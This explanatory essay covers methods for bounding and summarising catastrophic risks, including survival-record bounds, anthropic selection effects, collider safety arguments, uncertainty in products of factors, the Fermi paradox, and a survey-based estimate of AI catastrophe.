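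None of this bounds the risk from new technologies. For nearly all of those 200,000 years nobody had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus, so the record contains almost no trials of either. Starting the count in 1945 gives 80 years without extinction and a bound of nearly 4% a year, which is compatible with a 98% chance of extinction within a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a different calculation, in which both inputs are guesses, to suggest that human-made risks are higher than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the natural rate.

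The bound is still useful for checking claims about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Someone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above one in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14.

### Records that only survivors can read

Anyone who examines humanity's record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk has been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes such records misleading. They called the histories that would have left no one to observe them the "anthropic shadow".

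In the main example given by Ćirković and his colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors can have lived through only the first two kinds of period, so they will find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or one in 11. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times higher. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would find none in their records. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that historical records should give us no confidence about events certain to destroy humanity.

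Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors of a very dangerous world would see too few eruptions, but argues that such a world would probably have no survivors by now. The existence of survivors is therefore evidence that the world is not that dangerous.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and people look back on 11 periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in 11. Humanity has a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower one, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among worlds where humanity survives, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. Combining the two effects by dividing 280 by 3.9 gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of one in 11, which is the rate people observed.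 Someone comparing the same two rates for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses would get the same odds. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies the probability of the record equally under both hypotheses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence does not depend on its volcanoes. Unlike us, she could have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. But she has the same evidence as we do about the rate of eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why her conclusions from it should differ from ours. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues that the effect should not change risk estimates, although its author describes the argument as extremely uncertain.

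The remaining disagreement is about whether one's own existence counts as evidence. Ćirković and his colleagues in effect take the existence of observers as given and ask what those observers would see. Thomas counts our existence as something we have learned about the world. He admits that this relies on contested views about how to reason when the event in question affects how many people ever live. An advantage of his position is that someone estimating a coin's bias does not first have to work out how each toss affects the future population.

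Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the selection effect. They supposed that a species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction raises their one-in-a-million bound from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the step always takes 200,000 years, the bound disappears, because every species that studied its past would find a record at least that long. They thought a fixed delay implausible, partly because modern behaviour such as art appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe.

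Thomas thinks no correction was needed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the likelihood of a long record under each extinction rate, given that humans survived long enough to become observers. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood becomes the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a constant, and the bounds return to their uncorrected values. The dispute makes little practical difference here unless one believes in something close to a fixed delay.

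### Cosmic rays and the Brookhaven collider

Physicists used a similar argument in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start colliding gold nuclei. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had several theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory.

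Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been colliding with the Moon and with each other for billions of years. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revision of a report for Brookhaven's director, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) calculated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on the Moon's surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. A strangelet made there would be moving fast and would probably break up before it stopped, so they divided the number by a million. That left the equivalent of 10²² collisions, none of which had destroyed the Moon. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and dividing this by 10²² gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

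Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wanted an argument that would work even if collisions produced only slow strangelets. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out nearly at rest. Strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would be fast, because a cosmic ray that hits a stationary target carries the debris along with it. They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz allowed strangelets to cause at most half that number, which gave a bound of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision.

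The table gives the published bounds for a ten-year run of RHIC. The last two concern vacuum decay, the possibility that a high-energy collision could change empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Iron and lower energies are as dangerous as gold at RHIC's energies |
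| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | Iron is as dangerous as gold |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Lower energies are as dangerous as RHIC's |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies | None | Too few natural collisions |
| Supernova rate, rapid destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Strangelets last long enough to end up in stars |
| Supernova rate, very slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | As above, with the Earth lasting up to billions of years |
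| Supernova rate, iron at lower energies | 10⁻²¹ | Strangelets last long enough to end up in stars; iron and lower energies are as dangerous as gold at RHIC's energies |
| Survival of our region of space, iron | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | Natural iron collisions are as dangerous as RHIC's |
| Survival of our region of space, heavy nuclei | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Heavy nuclei are as common in fast cosmic rays as in slower ones |

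All the bounds from the Moon also assume that some of the strangelets would have been slow enough to survive there. The supernova bounds fail if strangelets decay after, say, a second, because they would vanish long before reaching a star but could still do damage at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues considered these possibilities contrived, but conceded that under worst-case assumptions observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found several more ways the bounds could fail, none of which weakened the theoretical case.

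Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on that theoretical case. Using a deliberately generous model of how particles clump together, they estimated the chance of RHIC making one representative dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This is consistent with the 10⁻⁵ in the table, which is an upper bound, even though the two figures differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. Neither figure includes the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

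The Moon bounds also hold with less confidence than it appears. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, with a note added in 2015, observes that Jaffe and colleagues set the expected number of strangelets on the Moon at one. The Moon would then have had a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of surviving, so its survival is not surprising. Using the 5% threshold of the rule of three would raise the expected number to three and make each Moon bound three times weaker.

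### Vacuum decay and black holes

Selection effects matter less for strangelets than for vacuum decay, because we can see that other stars have not blown up, but nobody could observe a past vacuum decay in our region of space. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to avoid this problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. According to Thomas's explanation of the calculation, this rules out an average interval shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas thinks the Earth's formation date was not needed, because applying the rule of three to 13.7 billion years without a vacuum decay gives a tighter limit of about 4.5 billion years.

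Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk of a catastrophe caused by accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. They combined an upper bound on the natural risk, about one in a billion per year, with earlier work that put the added risk from accelerators at less than a thousandth of the natural risk. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's late formation is little evidence about catastrophes that strike only existing planets. For instance, Tegmark and Bostrom had included hostile robots that colonise space, which would be more likely to go to existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. The objection leaves the argument about vacuum decay largely intact, because such decay would also prevent new planets from forming.

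The Large Hadron Collider raised a different fear, that it would make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate at once. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, supposed that it was stable and calculated how fast it would grow inside the Earth. In some theories, it would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. In the others, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have destroyed these stars well before they reached the ages that astronomers observe. The paper therefore rules out the dangerous cases, given the physics it assumes, but does not give a numerical probability.

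Physicists have to repeat arguments of this kind as colliders become more powerful, because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their margin of safety would be about 50,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider than at RHIC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider and ruled out stable, electrically charged black holes.

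### How small a bound has to be

Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent showed that this was wrong: with a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision and 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that time is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the revised report omitted such remarks and stated that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version.

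He proposed judging a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. Multiplying by a world population of six billion gives the expected number of deaths. For the main supernova bound this is 120:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Multiplying the weakest of the revised Moon bounds, 10⁻⁵, by a world population of 6 billion gives 60,000 expected deaths. Such figures show how much expected harm the cosmic-ray evidence does not rule out. They are not forecasts, since the true risk may well be zero. Kent doubted that anybody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called the multiplication "absurd".

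Kent then compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect forbid a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population would require a risk of catastrophe below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or below 10⁻²² if one also counts the people who could live over the next billion years. The only strangelet bound that meets the 10⁻¹⁵ limit is the 10⁻²¹ that Jaffe and colleagues got by redoing the supernova calculation for iron at lower energies. Spread over ten years, that bound is about 10⁻²² per year, roughly equal to the stricter limit, but it holds only if lower-energy iron collisions are as dangerous as RHIC's.

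Critics replied that such limits ignore the benefits of research and might halt many other activities. Kent partly agreed, but pointed out that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent was unconvinced, since we do not normally let people impose an avoidable danger on others just because a larger natural one exists. He wanted general agreement on acceptable limits well before any such experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

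## How uncertainty in the factors spreads through the product

An analyst may take one input range from a panel of experts and another from a long record without a catastrophe, and must combine them to report a range for the final risk figure. The width of that final range depends on how wide each input range is and on how likely the inputs are to be wrong in the same direction.

### Adding on a logarithmic scale

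The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If P is the product of X₁ to Xₙ, then:

ln P = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln Xₙ

Sums of uncertain quantities are much easier to handle than products. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If the quantities are independent, the variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) is also the sum of their variances. A lognormal factor has a normally distributed logarithm, and independent normal quantities add up to another normal quantity. The product of independent lognormal factors is therefore lognormal too, a rule that nuclear physicists use in *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010). If the logarithm of factor i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the product has:

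μ = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ  
σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

median = e^μ  
90% interval = e^(μ − 1.645σ) to e^(μ + 1.645σ)  
mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Adding the variances requires the analyst's uncertainties about the factors to be independent, meaning that learning the true value of one factor would not change the analyst's beliefs about the others. The steps themselves need not be independent. If the estimates of the factors tend to be too high or too low together, the true range is wider than these formulas give.

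Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, as in Carlsmith's model, and the analyst gives each factor a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.316 and an error factor of 3. (The median is the square root of one tenth, so six of them multiply to one in 1,000.) The 90% interval for each factor runs from about 10.5% to 95%. For the product:

σᵢ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668  
σ² = 6 × 0.668² = 2.68, so σ = 1.636  
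error factor = e^(1.645 × 1.636) = 14.7

median = 0.316⁶ = 0.1%  
90% interval = about 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68  
mean = 0.1% × e^(2.68/2) = 0.38%

The error factor of the product is 3 raised to the power √6, or about 15. This is much smaller than 3⁶, which is 729, because some factors will probably turn out higher than their medians and others lower, so the errors partly cancel. Each input was uncertain by only a factor of 3 either way, but the top of the product's interval is still more than 200 times the bottom.

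The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution even when the factors themselves are not lognormal. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many small independent contributions is approximately normal. But a risk model may have only six or seven factors, and if one is far more uncertain than the rest, the shape of its distribution will show in the distribution of the product.

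### Simulating the product

Each lognormal distribution in the example puts about 4% of its weight on values above 1, which a probability cannot take. Baker and Tatom, in *Uncertainty Modeling Enhancement Concepts in Quantitative Risk Assessment Methodology*, list the same defect among the problems with the US Defense Department's model of the dangers from stored explosives.

One way to avoid it is to use a log-uniform distribution from 0.1 to 1. This gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 0.1 to 0.2 gets as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 1. Its median is also 0.316, and its spread on a logarithmic scale is almost the same as before. But the formulas for lognormal factors no longer apply. According to *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019), computing the product numerically is far simpler for most other distributions.

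Monte Carlo simulation is the usual method. For the six log-uniform factors, it works like this:

1. The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 for each factor.
2. It converts each u into the value that has a share u of the factor's distribution below it. For this distribution, the value is 10^(u − 1), so a u of 0.20 becomes 0.158.
3. It multiplies the six values and stores the product. If the six random numbers are 0.20, 0.71, 0.55, 0.93, 0.08 and 0.62, the product is 0.12%.
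4. It repeats these steps, say 100,000 times.
5. It sorts the stored products. The 50,000th is approximately the median, the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of the 90% interval, and the average of all of them estimates the mean.

The median is again 0.1%, and the 90% interval still runs from about 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68. The mean falls slightly, from 0.38% to 0.36%, so the impossible values had little effect in this case.

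Redrawing any value above 1 from the original lognormal distributions lowers the mean of the product to about 0.19% and the median to about 0.07%. This is a larger reduction than the log-uniform distributions produce. Redrawing removes the largest values of every factor without putting values near 1 in their place, whereas a log-uniform distribution has substantial weight just below 1. An analyst who cuts off a distribution at 1 should therefore check whether it still matches what the experts meant.

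A simulation's sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. In the log-uniform example, the estimated mean would typically be off by about 3% with 10,000 draws, and reducing that error to 0.3% would take a million. More draws don't correct the error from a badly chosen input distribution.

Baker and Tatom used a simulation to test the formulas in the explosives model, which multiplies factors such as the yearly chance of an explosion, the number of people nearby and the chance that each would die. The simulation's outer loop ran 50,000 times, each time drawing new values for the unknown quantities, and its inner loop used those values to simulate 50,000 years of chance variation. With lognormal inputs, the formulas and the simulation agreed to within about 1%. With a mixture of lognormal, normal and triangular inputs, the expected number of deaths agreed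 to within 6%, but the standard deviation differed by up to 38%. Baker and Tatom had simplified the formulas to work with any input distribution, and they thought that such inconsistencies between the two methods explained much of the gap.

### Why the mean stays put

The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, whatever the shapes of their distributions. For two quantities X and Y, the mean of XY is the sum of every possible product xy, weighted by its probability:

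E[XY] = Σₓ Σᵧ xy × P(X = x and Y = y)

Independence allows the joint probability to be split into two:

E[XY] = Σₓ Σᵧ xy × P(X = x) × P(Y = y)

The terms in x can then come outside the sum over y:

E[XY] = (Σₓ x P(X = x)) × (Σᵧ y P(Y = y)) = E[X] × E[Y]

We can extend the result to three factors by treating XY as a single quantity and multiplying it by the third, and to any number of factors by repeating this step. For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums. Each of the six lognormal factors in the example has a mean of 0.395, so the mean of their product is 0.395⁶, or 0.38%, as before.

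It follows that an analyst who becomes less sure of the inputs, without changing the mean of any of them, should leave the mean of the product alone. The rest of the distribution does change. The table keeps the mean of each lognormal factor at 0.395 and varies only its error factor. (The widest inputs put more than 7% of their weight above 1, so the last row is only an illustration.)

| Error factor of each input | Mean of the product | Median | 90% interval |
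|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 0.38% | 0.38% | None |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.22% | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 82 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.10% | 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68 |
| 5 | 0.38% | 0.02% | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 90 |

The median equals the mean divided by e^(σ²/2), so it falls as σ² grows. The mean also depends more on rare high values. The top 5% of the distribution supplies half of the mean with an error factor of 3 and more than three-quarters with an error factor of 5. Between those two rows, even the upper end of the 90% interval falls, from 1 in 68 to 1 in 90, so almost every figure in the report looks more reassuring although the analyst is less certain.

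If the analyst instead keeps the median of each input fixed and widens the range around it, the median of the product stays the same and the mean rises. Britton and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect using their component, which has a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours. With an error factor of 9, treating 50 as the mean gives a median of about 20, while treating it as the median gives a mean of 122. Aerospace analysts typically hold the mean fixed, often without a strong reason. Britton and colleagues recommend holding the median fixed by default, because extra uncertainty should not make a component look safer.

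Baker and Tatom's project moved in the opposite direction. The explosives model had treated its point estimates as medians, although some of the scientists who supplied them had meant them as means. Treating them as means lowered the results by 41% to 94% in four test cases. When experts give a single best guess, analysts need to ask what kind of average it is before they put a distribution around it, and decide separately which average to report at the end.

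### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning extraterrestrials. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each would produce many civilisations, but astronomers have found none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes from multiplying a single estimate for each factor and ignoring the uncertainty.

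They began with a made-up example. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is exactly 0.1. The probability per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it has none is tiny:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

They then supposed that each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The mean of each factor is still 0.1, so the average number of civilisations is still 100. But in a Monte Carlo simulation, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time, so an empty galaxy would be unremarkable, though it would be astonishing under the first calculation. The median product is about one-eleventh of the mean, which corresponds to roughly nine civilisations, and in about a quarter of draws the expected number is less than one. A few draws with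 thousands of civilisations keep the average at 100, but they don't make an empty galaxy any less likely in the other draws.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R* × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f_c × L

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* estimates N, the number of civilisations, in two ways. The first starts from dozens of published estimates, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. It splits these estimates into their factors, draws a value for each factor at random from the published values, and multiplies the results. A low figure for the origin of life from one paper could then be combined with a low figure for intelligence from another, which gave some products far below any published estimate. In an online summary of the paper, Sandberg adds that the published estimates lean towards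 optimism, because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject.

For the second method, they set the ranges themselves from what scientists know about each factor. All but one of the distributions are log-uniform.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fₚ | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| nₑ | Habitable planets for each star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
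| fₗ | Share of habitable planets where life starts | Based on a lognormal rate |
| fᵢ | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those with detectable civilisations | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

They calculated fₗ from the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable material (λ), the volume available on the planet (V) and the time available (t):

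fₗ = 1 − e^(−λVt)

The time could be from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), because life might need a thin film of unusually concentrated chemicals. The rate is even more uncertain. If life required large molecules to form by random search, the expected wait would grow exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a modest uncertainty about the size would make the rate enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues gave the product, λVt, a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a median of one origin of life per planet, a high figure that worked against their argument.

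| Result | Published estimates recombined | Ranges set by Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Probability that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Probability that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% | 38% |

An N below 1 serves as an approximation for humanity being alone in the galaxy, and an N below 10⁻¹⁰ for humanity being alone in the observable universe. In both columns, the mean suggests a crowded galaxy, but a substantial share of the distribution lies below 1.

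None of these figures takes into account that astronomers have detected no other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues then used Bayes' theorem to include this evidence, which reduces the weight of the draws with many civilisations. The size of the reduction depends on what the lack of detections rules out. Finding no signal from 1,000 nearby stars raises the probability of being alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. If a long-lived civilisation would have settled the whole galaxy by now, the absence of settlers raises the probability of being alone in the galaxy to 99.6%, and in the observable universe to 85%.

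The update mostly changes the least certain factor. Across the kinds of evidence considered, the median of fₗ dropped by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and that of L by a factor of about 2 at most. On these inputs, the silence is mainly evidence that life rarely starts. It is only weak evidence about humanity's future, although some writers had treated it as a warning that civilisations soon destroy themselves.

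### Disputes over the inputs

Critics have concentrated on fₗ because it contributes more than 99% of the log variance of N. Sandberg and colleagues took most of the other ranges from astronomy or published estimates, but they built the range for fₗ from an abstract model of chemistry. fₗ also cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so discovering a new way for life to start could widen the distribution and, under their method, make life look rarer.

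If we replace their distribution for fₗ with a log-uniform one from 0.01 to 1 and change nothing else, the lowest value N can take is 10⁻⁷, so the 38% chance of being alone in the observable universe falls to zero. The chance that N is below 1 falls from 52% to about 20%. An empty galaxy would still be unsurprising, so the answer to Fermi's question about our own galaxy remains fairly secure, but the claim about the universe depends entirely on fₗ. The conclusion about humanity's future is also less secure, because L, with a range of eight orders of magnitude, would now be the most uncertain factor, and the silence would be stronger evidence against long-lived civilisations.

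The usual reason for putting a floor of 0.01 under fₗ is that life appeared early in the Earth's history. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis calculated in 2002 that, with 95% confidence, life starts on more than 13% of sufficiently old Earth-like planets. But they began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which almost excludes very low values. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reviews an analysis with a log-uniform prior, in which life's early start is only weak evidence for a high rate and moderately low rates remain "very much in play". Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, likewise found that the lower limit on the probability of life depends strongly on the prior. The early start of life therefore cannot justify the floor, although this does not justify a tail as long as the one Sandberg and colleagues used.

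The existence of humanity might supply a lower limit on the expected number of civilisations. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that the equation counts all civilisations, including ours, so any estimate must leave a reasonable chance of at least one. If the expected number in the observable universe is n, that chance is 1 − e^(−n), which reaches 5% when n is 0.051. They discard all draws with a lower n. In their rerun of the second method, the share of draws with an expected number below 1 fell from 48% to 32% for the galaxy, and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe.

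This argument depends on treating our own existence as evidence. In the dispute about the anthropic shadow, Thomas accepted that premise, while Ćirković and his colleagues in effect did not. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that it is contested. Their remaining 97.6% is the share of draws in which the expected number of civilisations, including ours, exceeds 1, not the probability that another civilisation exists. By their formula, when the expected number is exactly 1 and at least one civilisation exists, the chance of a second is only 42%.

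Their starting figures of 48% and 26% were already lower than the 52% and 38% that Sandberg and colleagues reported. Baak and Snoek attribute the gap to the unusually flat tail of the original distribution, but a difference in units would explain it. They list the spread of λVt as 50 without giving a unit. If they mean units of natural logarithm, the spread is only about 22 orders of magnitude, which gives almost exactly their figures. A spread of 50 orders of magnitude gives the figures Sandberg and colleagues reported. Although both spreads are enormous, the choice between them changes the estimated chance of being alone in the universe by 12 percentage points.

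Other researchers have put a distribution directly on how common civilisations are, rather than deriving it from seven factors. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Brian Lacki used a prior that allows for extremely small probabilities and got an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. Under different assumptions, his estimate ranged from 1.4% to 47%. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, instead simulated the chance that the Earth would have received a signal since the start of the space age. Across a wide range of inputs with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance was below 42%, and it was below 6% if life elsewhere usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, as it did here. These results support the claim that silence should not surprise us much, but they leave the number of civilisations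 very uncertain.

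## Mean, median and geometric mean of the same distribution

Analysts often estimate a full distribution for a risk but report only one number from it. In the six-factor example, they could correctly report either the mean, 0.38%, or the median, 0.1%. The mean is nearly four times as large because it averages over the whole distribution, including the small chance that the risk is very high, while the median marks only the midpoint.

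### Which question each figure answers

The mean gives the chance that the event happens. Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of a disaster is one of several values, p₁ to pₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ. The overall chance of the disaster is then:

P(disaster) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The mean of the distribution is the figure to use for bets and expected losses. In the six-factor example, a fair price for a ticket that pays £1,000 if the catastrophe happens is £3.80. An insurer that used the median would charge £1. If it sold such tickets on 10,000 unrelated hazards, each with its own unknown probability drawn from this distribution, it would collect enough to pay 10 claims but should expect 38.

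The median is useful for describing the middle of the distribution because a few extreme values barely change it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to expected losses.

Some decisions depend on a threshold. If a regulator must close any plant with a risk above 1%, the relevant figure is the share of the distribution above 1%. That share does not show how far above the threshold the risk might be.

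The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)  
p = O / (1 + O)

The geometric mean of odds is the centre of the distribution on a logarithmic scale of odds. For small probabilities with a lognormal distribution, it is almost the same as the median.

| Summary of the six-factor example | Value | What it is for |
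|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38% | Bets and expected losses |
| Median | 0.10% | The middle of the distribution |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 0.10% | The centre on a logarithmic scale |
| Share of the distribution above 1% | 8% | A rule that applies above 1% |

About 79% of this distribution lies below its mean of 0.38%. The risk is therefore probably lower than 0.38%, but £3.80 is still a fair price for the ticket.

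A mean alone also doesn't show whether the risk is moderate throughout or concentrated in a few cases. Suppose engineers estimate that each of two dams has a 1% chance of failing. They are sure of this figure for the first dam. The second has a 10% chance of a hidden crack, and its risk of failure is 9.1% with a crack and 0.1% without one. A failure would cost £1 billion, so the expected loss is £10 million for either dam, and a £20 million repair is not worthwhile. But if an inspection of the second dam found a crack, the expected loss would rise to £91 million, and the repair would save £71 million more than it cost. Since the chance of finding a crack is 10%, the inspection is worth up to £7.1 million. Inspecting the first dam for cracks is worth nothing, even though its mean risk is the same.

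### A survey about AI catastrophe

In 2022 a dispute arose over which of these summaries to use for AI risk. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on the subject. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It would have counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) by the health economist Froolow, uses the method with which Sandberg and his colleagues had recombined published estimates of the number of alien civilisations.

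Froolow adapted Carlsmith's six premises to the Future Fund's question. He dropped the premise about whether people will be able to build the systems and added one to exclude AI that somebody deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. He then surveyed readers of forums and a blog where AI risk is a common topic. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table comes from an early version of the essay, hosted by Open Philanthropy.

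| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
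| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow regarded the 18.7% as the answer one gets by ignoring uncertainty. To account for uncertainty, he picked one answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied them together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the products was 1.6%, which he used as his headline figure. About half the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

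He explained that high and low answers do not cancel out in a product. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, their product is about 1.3%, and even a probability of 100% for the sixth step cannot raise it. He concluded that people who worry about AI were systematically overestimating the risk because they used middling values for every step.

### Where the 18.7% went

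Low answers pull down many of the products, but this cannot explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. When answers are drawn independently, the expected product equals the product of the mean answers. If that product had been 18.7%, the 5,000 products should have averaged about 18.7%. A commenter who objected to the headline figure gave the products' arithmetic mean as 9.65%.

The discrepancy arises because the "averages" in the survey table are geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities, as Froolow explains in a note to a revised version of the essay. When another commenter asked him to use ordinary means instead, the product of the six came to 9.74%. This is close to the simulation's 9.65%, so the resampling had preserved the mean, as it should. Froolow attributed the small gap to missing answers.

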